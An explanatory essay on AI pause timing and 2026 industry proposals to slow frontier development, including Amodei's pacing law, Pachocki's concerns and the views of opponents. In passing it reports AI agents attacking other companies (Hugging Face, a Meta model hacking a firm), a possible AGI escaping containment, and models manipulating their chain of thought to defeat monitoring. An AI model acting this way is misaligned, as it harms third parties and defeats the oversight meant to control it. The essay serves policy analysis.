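Unlike most proposed pauses, Bostrom's comes after the capability exists, and perhaps after someone has built the complete system, but before its owners fully scale it up or deploy it widely. In his model, AGI can cause a catastrophe only at launch, so he assumes that developers can hold it safely until then. He does consider that the world could be more dangerous during the pause if near-AGI systems spread bioweapons or help start a war. If the death rate doubled, the best pause for a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to 6.6 months. But he doesn't model the system escaping while researchers study it.

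An AGI would probably be better at escaping than OpenAI's agents were. A rival could also steal the system, or its owner could use it privately to develop a stronger one. In the earlier illustration, if holding the system added a 5% annual chance of catastrophe to the 2.5% death rate, the best wait would fall from 3.2 years to zero. Launching immediately would still carry a 20% risk, so people in that position would wish they had paused before building the system. The case for Bostrom's timing therefore depends on how well the system can be contained. Someone who doubts that it can be contained could still favour a fairly late pause, but would want to stop while the strongest model was too weak to escape or do serious harm.

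### Spending the lead

Bostrom thinks a relatively attractive way to arrange a late pause is for the leading developer to use some or all of its lead for extra precautions. This would not require a new regulator, and the pause would end automatically once a competitor caught up. If the case for caution were very clear, that competitor might agree to stop too. He worries more about a government-imposed pause, which could last too long or exempt military projects. An international ban might become permanent, because it would leave no country where development could continue.

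But Bostrom also says that it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. The pause he prefers could therefore be much shorter than the pauses his model supports. A lead of three or four months would allow time for the first burst of safety research and, at his rates, reduce a 20% risk to about 14%. Pausing for another year would reduce it to 10.5%, but would require an agreement with competitors or help from a government. If American and Chinese projects are level, he suggests that both could suspend large training runs for a limited time while inspectors check that their biggest AI centres are idle.

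### Whose lives count, and who decides

Häggström was one of several critics who faulted Bostrom's paper for considering only people alive today. Bostrom helped found the school of thought that gives great weight to future generations, and his 2003 work showed that even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström calls the limits Bostrom places on his argument a kind of deniability clause that lets Bostrom present a reckless policy and then say he was only exploring one point of view.

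How long to wait depends heavily on whom we count. If the aim is for humanity to survive, the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy civilisation first, rather than that individuals die in the meantime. In his 2023 post, Alexander put the chance of extinction or social collapse within 100 years at over 50% if nobody builds advanced AI. Spread evenly, 50% over a century is about 0.7% a year. Replacing the 2.5% death rate with that figure, with a 20% AI risk and r at 0.3, lengthens the wait from 3.2 years to about 7.3 and lowers the risk at launch from 7.7% to 2.3%. Alexander expects these dangers to take a few generations to reach crisis level, so the wait should probably be longer still. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) similarly found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people should accept a higher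 risk.

In the comments under the paper, Bostrom told critics that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is correct, but thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. That is probably true, but a government can care less about future people and still care whether any exist.

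Another critic noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, the first calculation would support a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that the calculation shows only when life expectancy rises, and was never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models include more of what people care about. He also thought there might be moral reasons to treat killing a random group of people differently from allowing a technology to develop, and pointed out that killing a random group would leave survivors and victims with extremely unequal lives.

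The critic still objected, because the later models also accept large risks. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, the critic argued, should consider a 97% chance of extinction worse than the certain death of 97% of people, since survivors could rebuild. Most people would find even the second option horrifying, so this is a strong objection to basing policy on life expectancy alone. It is a weaker objection to the argument about timing, because someone who refuses to launch until the risk is very low can still believe that safety research will go fastest once AGI exists.

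Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, complained that the model leaves out much of what living people want, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children favours a later launch, but concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one. He had set aside the wish for humanity to survive as a topic for possible future work.

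Kulveit also said that the surgery comparison gives the patient no say in the operation. Häggström makes the same point about consent, which he says the paper never mentions. He thinks a company should have the consent of at least a solid majority before it builds superintelligence, though he would not require everyone on Earth to agree. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient who makes the final decision still benefits from knowing the odds, and that his analysis did not address who should decide.

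That answer works for one patient, but people's interests differ, as Bostrom acknowledges. The old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch, while healthy young people can wait for a safer one. A heart patient can also refuse surgery without affecting anyone else's operation, but launching superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk at the same time.

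## Slowing down without stopping: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies said the industry was moving too fast, though they did not ask anyone to stop. They want to keep training stronger models at a slower pace and want governments to hold their competitors to the same pace.

### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, employees of the frontier companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which 1,386 people have now signed. The signatories note that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They write that nobody knows how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Governments and companies may then need a way to gain time. Competition discourages any one of them from slowing down alone, and nobody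 yet has the tools to slow frontier development as a whole.

In one sentence, the signatories ask the US government to back international work on the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". They do not ask the government to use them. A person could sign while believing that AI should slow down now, or only that it might have to one day.

This probably helps to explain who signed the new statement. Hardly anyone inside the leading companies supported the 2023 letter, which asked them to halt training. The new statement's signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and Thinking Machines (John Schulman), as well as Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence. Amodei and Clark signed for Anthropic.

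Some signatories added comments that went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world had to coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. Sutskever warned that the tools would work only if countries used them together, and that a bad version could make things worse. Schulman wanted the laboratories to start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

### Amodei's change of mind

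Puel (2026) recalls in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January 2026, Amodei still thought slowing AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing for slowing down anyway.

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The second was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei wrote that similar but less severe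 incidents had happened at Anthropic and elsewhere, and that every frontier company should act as if its own agents had carried out the Hugging Face attack.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to its systems and staff. They would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and help assess both the training process and the finished models. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else. By the end of November it had evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture inside the company, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

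The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Amodei said some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, even when they have a good reason.

In the third step, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Meanwhile, the democratic governments would make it harder for China to catch up. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* says Amodei's proposals include export controls on chips and action against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

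The first step does not slow development by itself. It is meant to let a company prove that it is keeping a promise to slow down, because every company says it would slow down more readily if it could trust the others. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of essays by technology executives, objected in his newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors matter only because a government can punish the bank. An evaluator invited in by a company has no such power. Amodei has since partly answered this objection by proposing that the law require embedded evaluators.

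If the steps provided an extra year or two, Amodei would use the time mainly for alignment. Companies would study the failures of current models, fix what they could and have outside evaluators confirm the results before moving on. He expected that progress would still seem fast.

### Why Amodei rejects a pause

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed the last point.

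Amodei's first reason is a strong argument against a pause by American companies alone. It is much weaker against a pause that China joins and other countries can verify, which is what most advocates of a long pause want. Amodei could answer that such an agreement is unlikely, but that would make the pause infeasible, and he has not yet shown that it would be undesirable. The strength of his second reason depends on how long the pause lasts. A year without new frontier models would delay some cures, but so would the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by slowing down.

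The disagreement therefore depends mostly on whether developers can make AI safe while they keep building it. Amodei thinks the danger depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so he dislikes comparing AI development to a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He wrote of the risks that, with the right choices, "we can make them very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work solves most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but doubts that it will be enough for superintelligence.

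### Five principles for a law

Amodei wants Congress to pass a law built on five principles. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to Parekh's (2026) *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*.

A company would have to assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or government-licensed testers would then examine the models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its training, internal use or release through a defined process meant to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. The third principle would require embedded evaluators.

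These rules go further than the power Amodei requested in June, which was to block dangerous deployments, because they also cover training and a company's own use of its models.

The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei points out that AI companies have used models for years to do small parts of their research, such as writing code that filters data. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors with no human involved, and he wants the law to set a limit before that point. After a company trained a significantly more capable model, it would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using that model to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The AI Futures Project's version of the rule sets the wait at nine months or more.

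Under the fifth principle, called "pacing the frontier", the government would slow development more directly. Amodei considers having it either limit the computing power that companies use for AI research or block the training or use of models that pass certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. CyberScoop reported that he is open to both but prefers the second because it gives companies a reason to make their models safer.

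This second method looks much like a pause. If every leading company reached a threshold and none could show that its next model was safe enough, all of them would have to stop training stronger models until one could. But unlike in the pause Yudkowsky or Dickens wants, development would continue by default and stop only if someone found a particular model too dangerous.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks this asks too much of the regulator. He argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the science of risk assessment is still so immature that judgements about which models to block would be contested. He still wants the government to have the authority to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh their own profits against the public's safety. But he would rather slow progress by limiting computing power, which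 a regulator can measure.

### What 14 days would buy

Anthropic has begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily, starting with its own 14-day version of the waiting period. Parekh notes that staff may still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait. Since much AI research advances both safety and capabilities, the effect of the wait will depend heavily on how Anthropic classifies its projects and whether the embedded evaluators agree.

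Researchers who are waiting for the new model go on working with the old one, so they lose less than the full 14 days. As a rough illustration, suppose a new model lets them work s times as fast as its predecessor did. A wait of W days then costs them

W × (1 − 1/s) days of progress.

If the new model makes research 25% faster, a 14-day wait delays the next generation by 2.8 days, and a wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 12 to 18 days. If it makes research twice as fast, the delays are 7 days and 30 to 45 days. Häggström reached a total of 84 days for six generations by assuming no progress during the waits. With a 25% speed-up, the six waits would delay progress by only about 17 days.

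Lifland used a much more detailed model and got somewhat larger numbers. He estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration. These are medians of very wide distributions. For the longer waits, he generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement to a model. He likes the idea and sees value in practising it now, but he wants a longer wait.

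Besides objecting to the length of the 14-day wait, Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. Amodei doesn't accept that he is on such a course. He calls the wait a first small step and an experiment, and says Anthropic may lengthen it over time. He argues that even a short wait prevents a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

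The illustration gives a different reason to question the choice of 14 days. If each new model speeds up research only a little, a 90-day wait would set Anthropic back less than three weeks per generation, which it could probably accept at least once. If each model speeds up research a great deal, the wait would set Anthropic back much further, but Amodei thinks the world most needs the wait in that situation. Waiting would therefore set a company acting alone back most when it does the most good, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

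### Six weeks without a training run

Anthropic also put off pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. The company wanted time to improve the new model's alignment and to protect its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January.

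Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. It also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dozens of technical staff have moved from building models to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 others, including several of the most senior, are now following, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

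Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. Both could be right. Anthropic loses six weeks on one large training run, and its rivals may gain on it. But its researchers keep working, so they will have better methods when the run starts, and they can keep improving its existing models until then.

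The delay's value therefore lies mostly in the safety work. Moving more than 100 people, including some leaders of capability research, could matter more than the dates because it shifts effort from making models stronger to controlling them. The effect depends on how long they stay in safety work. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic moved the earlier group indefinitely.

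### A year or two, or many years

In September Amodei hoped that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks it would take many years of slower progress to make the risk very small. He doesn't believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligent AI. The United States' lead over China is much shorter than many years, so he concludes that a domestic slowdown will not be enough without an international agreement. He notes that Amodei rarely mentions such an agreement in the November essay and seems to think a domestic slowdown could achieve most of what is needed.

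Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If American companies slowed down by a year or two while Chinese developers kept their present speed, the Americans would fall behind before the time was up. His plan therefore needs either an agreement with China or export controls strong enough to lengthen the lead considerably. He asks for both, but the agreement may not happen, and the controls would have to work quickly.

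Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume development only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. Amodei wants to slow down first and negotiate while development continues. If alignment is as hard as Lifland thinks, Amodei's plan uses up the available time before anyone has secured enough of it. If Amodei is right, Lifland's plan would give up part of the American lead for a deal that might never come.

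### OpenAI and the alien mind

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the company's fullest case for slowing down in his September essay *An Alien Mind*, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in a commentary of the same name. Based on results inside the company, Pachocki strongly expects that AI progress could continue at its present speed until it becomes recursive self-improvement, and he is concerned that nobody is prepared for what would follow. He wrote that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", but he thinks this is not enough. He also wants international coordination and a way to hold companies to formal safety standards.

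His worry comes partly from OpenAI's own methods. The company has invested heavily in monitoring a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering, but Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less effective. Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷"AI刹车论"吓住* (2026), a Chinese commentary whose title means roughly "We mustn't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us", lists the causes he gives. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with conversation and tool use, they are getting better at manipulating that reasoning, and stronger pretraining lets them think well without writing anything down.

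Pachocki would respond by slowing the growth of capabilities and speeding up alignment research. To speed up alignment research, he ultimately relies on automated alignment researchers, meaning AI that works out how to align AI. He wrote that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics but gives this a lower priority because self-improvement and automated alignment research seem more urgent. Mowshowitz would prefer to reverse these priorities. As Dickens also argued, an AI that can do alignment research can probably do capability research too.

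Huxiu makes the same point more forcefully, asking how OpenAI, if it cannot follow its models' reasoning, will understand the automated researcher it builds to solve the problem. Pachocki also says that the best reason to keep training stronger models quickly is to defend against other dangerous AI. Huxiu replies that a company that argues both that it must be fastest and that everyone should slow down will act only on the first argument. Pachocki had added that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness, but his promise to hold back "as needed" lets OpenAI decide when that is necessary.

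On the day Pachocki called for a slowdown, OpenAI gave critics more material by announcing that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a human, according to *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the figure as a comparison with OpenAI's human researchers. A company isn't necessarily being dishonest when it warns of a danger and reports its progress towards it, and the public could hardly judge Pachocki's warning without such figures. Judging by this one, though, OpenAI did not yet seem to have slowed its own use of AI in research.

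Altman shared Pachocki's essay online, and he also responded favourably when Amodei published his own a few days later.

### Google DeepMind, Musk and the differences

Parekh writes that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, supported Amodei's September essay within hours. Hassabis's co-founder Legg had already signed the July statement, as had Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google. Stephanie Chan, a Google scientist who also signed, named Hassabis among the leaders who had publicly supported having the ability to slow down.

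Elon Musk, who had also signed the 2023 letter, endorsed the essay too. He runs SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. His support and Altman's make it harder to dismiss the proposal as one company's attempt to hold back its rivals. But it is easy to endorse an essay whose second and third steps need governments to act, and the endorsements did not commit either man to slow down first.

The companies differ most in what they have promised to do before others act. Puel calls the measures in Anthropic's September commitment to embedded evaluators modest, but says it was the first time a laboratory had promised anything of this kind on its own. Anthropic has since specified the number of days in its waiting period and a month for its next training run. Outsiders can therefore check whether it keeps its word, while Pachocki's promise has no comparable trigger.

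They also differ on using AI to build AI. Amodei wants to slow this by law, while Pachocki hopes to steer it towards alignment. Constantin reports that on 29 November, the day before Amodei made his proposal, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If Amodei's waiting period became law, DeepMind would have to wait two or three months before using each new model to help build AI.

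### Caution and commercial interest

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but distrusts him. When Amodei wrote his first essay, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to list its shares and telling investors about a possible market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that preserves the current order benefits whoever is ahead. Karpf added in his newsletter that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay the listing. It raised $81 billion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

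Caution has not hurt Anthropic's share price so far. The shares rose about 7% when trading opened after Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Many things move a share price, but investors evidently did not expect either measure to cost the company much. Dickens's fear that shareholders will resist a pause has not been tested, because Anthropic has not announced one.

Huxiu argues that a country trying to catch up never will if it slows down, and that audits and compulsory standards write the leaders' advantage into law. This could happen if the leaders wrote the rules. But it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary, because a company in second place can also build a dangerous model.

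Amodei mentions "regulatory capture", in which companies shape rules to protect themselves, among the accusations against Anthropic. Some of his proposals don't fit that accusation well. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they followed every regulation. A company seeking protection would normally ask for the opposite on both.

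His broader defence is what he calls the Race to the Top, in which Anthropic shows that a responsible practice is possible and competitors copy it because they want the same staff and customers. He describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a large part of its lead to do what it thought right.

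Critics in the AI safety community think the strategy has made things worse. Nolan reports that several prominent researchers broke with Anthropic in the months before the listing, some because they believed it had pushed the industry closer to recursive self-improvement. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters the day its shares began trading. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic has had to race towards superintelligence to set an example, and that others have followed it both in racing and in the example it set.

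Amodei accepts part of this. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but that by leading it also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. If so, Anthropic could slow down by more than 14 days at a time, and even lose first place, without giving up all of the influence it says it is racing to keep.

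## Developers who oppose a coordinated slowdown

Three days after Amodei published his September essay, Mark Zuckerberg answered that companies don't need to slow down together. Zuckerberg runs Meta, which develops the Muse AI models. On the same day, Jensen Huang, who runs the chip designer Nvidia, told a conference that the industry needs no new laws. Both think a company should stop when it finds that its own system is unsafe, but they object to any agreement or law that would make its competitors stop as well.

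### Zuckerberg and Meta

Zuckerberg wrote on X that every laboratory can move at whatever pace safe training requires on its own, and has the responsibility and the incentive to do so, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. He expects any laboratory that neglects alignment to fall behind, because people won't want agents that don't do what they ask. Another incentive is that a company whose model causes harm faces "significant liability".

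Zuckerberg cites Meta's own conduct as an example. The company delayed its Muse agent for several months to improve its safety and security, according to *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would." That is a fair criticism of companies that will be cautious only if their rivals are.

Zuckerberg also accepts outside scrutiny. He says Meta's AI division already uses independent evaluators, and he wants a larger and more diverse group of them across the industry. In August he promised that Meta's independent board could approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether releases met them, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He and Amodei therefore disagree less about inspection than about who should act on the results. Amodei wants a government that can hold back any leading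 company whose model is too dangerous, while Zuckerberg would leave that decision to the company.

Zuckerberg told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay from August 2026, he proposed "balance of power as the foundation of safety". He distrusts anyone who concludes that AI is so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it, because he thinks people who relied on an absolute power to look after them have not usually ended up safe. He would rather give everyone a superintelligent assistant.

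He also warned that any policy that slowed American releases, "even by a month", could let foreign models race ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country gains security by dropping safety rules, and argues that a race without safeguards endangers everyone in it.

Zuckerberg can consistently defend Meta's own delay of several months and oppose a national one, because other American companies are free to continue while Meta waits. But his warning would be hard to reconcile with Meta's delay if several laboratories found serious problems at the same time. By his principle, each of them should wait, and the United States would lose as much time as it would under a law. He must think either that this won't happen or that the lost time is justified when the companies themselves judge a delay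 necessary.

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. It plans to offer its AI agents free to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want it. In *Muse Wonder*, an October interview with Cheeky Pint (2026), Zuckerberg recalled committing roughly $100 billion or $200 billion to AI before he had seen the models it would pay for. How much a slowdown would hurt that investment depends on the rule. He says Meta devotes a significant majority of its computing power to serving people, so a limit on the share that companies spend on research might affect it less than its rivals, but a rule that delayed releases would affect its products directly.

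### Huang and Nvidia

Huang spoke at Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, where Amodei had defended his plan earlier in the same session. Huang said market forces were already pushing companies towards safety and no new laws or regulations were needed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He called the choice between speed and safety a false one, and said companies should pause to fix a product if they notice it isn't safe, but otherwise "run as fast as they can" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*).

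Some safety work improves a product, since an agent that follows instructions is more useful than one that doesn't. But Altman, who also sells AI, says that monitoring a model and preparing a safety case, a documented argument that it is safe enough, have significant costs, and that progress should be slower than it could be. If he is right, a company that takes these steps develops AI more slowly than one that skips them.

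A few days after Dreamforce, Huang told CBS News that AI had zero chance of destroying the world by 2030. He also wanted the industry to move at full speed, whatever others did. *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasts this with his earlier advice that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. He could hold both views if he expects that no company will feel that way. But even if AI has no chance of destroying the world by 2030, it could still cause a smaller disaster, such as the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, or a disaster of any size after 2030.

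Nvidia sells chips to companies whether or not they want a slowdown. A limit on computing power for research would probably reduce its sales, although companies would still need chips to run their existing models. Hsiao (2026) reports in *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* that Huang has suggested the alarm about AI and hacking also serves as a sales pitch. Both sides have a commercial interest, so it is hard to judge from their motives which is right.

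### Partial objections

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, criticizes Amodei's plan but does not oppose slowing down. Microsoft sells software and cloud computing and is a major investor in OpenAI. Nadella welcomed "deliberate pacing" to get alignment right and liked the idea of embedded evaluators. He objected to a handful of companies controlling the process and wants other businesses, other countries and universities to take part.

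Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and Legg, shares the aim of developing advanced AI safely. He complains that people treat models as if they were human, and criticises Anthropic's handling of Claude in particular. Huamani reports that Suleyman thinks this makes the risks worse. It could, for example, make people reluctant to restrict a model or switch it off. His complaint is compatible with a slowdown, because Anthropic could slow down and also stop describing Claude in human terms.

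Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, interviewed both Amodei and Huang at Dreamforce. He said afterwards that laboratories can set their own pace but that someone must hold them accountable. He did not say who should do this or how, so both Zuckerberg and many people who want stricter laws could agree with the statement.

Even Meta and Nvidia have taken part in some joint efforts. Meta's chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the July statement, which calls for pacing tools that would be of little use if Zuckerberg is right that the industry needs no coordination. Both companies later joined the White House accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments.

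Both camps also include supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Quartz (2026) lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and Musk among these supporters, but Musk endorsed Amodei's essay and Microsoft's Nadella accepts pacing.

### Whether incentives are enough

Customers can punish a company only for failures that they notice. The companies that OpenAI's agents attacked were harmed whether or not they were its customers. Some customers also want things that hurt others. A fraudster, for example, would be satisfied with an agent that follows every instruction. The hardest case is a model that serves its users well but would pursue other goals if it had the chance, because the company could not detect the problem from the model's sales.

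According to *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026), Meta had the incentives Zuckerberg describes when one of its models hacked another company, days before he published his August essay. This single incident shows that a company can have those incentives and still lose control of a model, though it doesn't prove that the incentives are useless.

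Liability fills part of the gap, because people who never bought a product can sue its maker. Meta itself provides some evidence that legal claims can cost even a very large company a lot of money and change its products. Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026) reports that Meta agreed in August to pay about $18 billion to settle claims that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. The agreement would also require Meta to limit teenagers' daily use and strengthen its age checks. But the settlement came many years after the platforms launched, and Meta could afford to pay it.

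When a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, other people bear the rest. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion and its next model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $10 billion. But the courts can take at most the $100 billion the company is worth, so its expected loss is only $1 billion, and other people bear the remaining $9 billion. Losing its customers would not add to the company's loss, because the $100 billion already includes the profits that investors expect from them.

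Now suppose the company could halve the risk by delaying the model, and that the delay would cost it $2 billion.

| | Release now | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Company's expected loss from a disaster | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Other people's expected loss | $9 billion | $4.5 billion |
| Cost of the delay to the company | none | $2 billion |
| Total cost to the company | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
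| Total cost to everyone | $10 billion | $7 billion |

The delay would save everyone together $3 billion but leave the company $1.5 billion worse off. A company that considered only its own money would release the model now. Markets usually produce this result when a company imposes most of a risk on others, even if nobody is reckless or misjudges the odds.

Liability should make the richest technology companies more careful than a start-up, because a company worth more than $1 trillion could in principle pay for all of the disaster's damage. But even these companies could not compensate people for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity, and nobody would be alive to sue after an extinction.

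Compulsory insurance would help smaller companies take the full harm into account. The delay cuts the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, so it is worth $2 billion to whoever would pay for the damage if

0.005 × amount they would pay > $2 billion,

which means an amount above $400 billion. The company can lose $100 billion itself, so it would need insurance for at least $300 billion more. The insurer would also have to reduce the premium when the company took more care, and to do that it would need to know how much safer the delay had made the model. Nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes from which to work this out. Few insurers would want to risk $300 billion on one customer anyway, especially if one failure made similar failures at other AI companies more likely.

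Nuclear power in the United States shows a possible compromise. Reactor owners must carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps what they owe beyond that. The government also licenses and inspects reactors rather than relying on insurance alone to keep them safe.

Regulation could require the $2 billion delay even if the company could not pay for a disaster. If the rule covered its competitors too, the company would be less likely to lose customers to them while it waited. But the regulator has to know which precautions are worth their cost, and a bad rule would make every company waste money. A government can use both methods, as Amodei's proposed law would.

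### Lost cures and lost growth

Zuckerberg's hopes for medicine are as ambitious as Amodei's. He and his wife, Priscilla Chan, set out to help scientists cure or prevent all diseases this century, and Zuckerberg now expects AI to make this possible much sooner. If he is right, more people will die of disease with every year of delay, and Bostrom tried to weigh those deaths against the risk.

The economic cost of a delay could also be very large. In simple growth models, AI able to replace human labour raises economic growth at least tenfold. If growth went from 3% to 30% a year, a one-year delay would leave the economy about 21% smaller at every later date while the fast growth lasted. To someone who cared only about expected output during that period, even removing a 20% risk of extinction would not quite justify the wait. One opponent of a pause compares it to pausing electricity in 1880,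 when electricity was still a small part of the economy but much of the later progress would depend on it.

That calculation treats extinction as a loss of output, which almost nobody does. It also makes the effect of the delay look more permanent than it is. The slower economy would reach any given size about 11 months after the faster one, and growth of 30% a year can't continue forever. Once that growth ended, the loss from having waited would shrink, while any deaths from an AI disaster would be permanent.

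A pause would not stop growth from existing models. At Dreamforce, Amodei estimated that companies were getting perhaps 5% or 10% of the technology's possible value. Businesses could spend years finding more uses for these models, though a pause might slow some of that work. For example, companies train robots partly in simulations, so a limit on chips would slow the development of useful robots.

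The growth argument is strongest against a late or long pause. The larger the share of growth that comes from new AI, the more growth a pause would sacrifice. So someone who worries mainly about the economy but expects a pause to be necessary at some point has a reason to want it before AI drives most growth. Dickens reaches a similar conclusion by considering how hard companies would fight a pause.

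### Rules that protect the leaders

Any coordinated slowdown needs someone to decide how fast companies may go. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exploring a joint standards body in September, Kitson reports. Hassabis had already proposed one modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which supervises the American brokerage firms that fund it. He thought the AI industry would probably have to fund the new body too, so that it could hire excellent staff and run large tests. Companies outside this group might reasonably ask whether its members would write rules that suited themselves. Ingham (2026) reports in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says AI needs no new laws or regulations* that Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, objected to the leading laboratories setting safety standards together.

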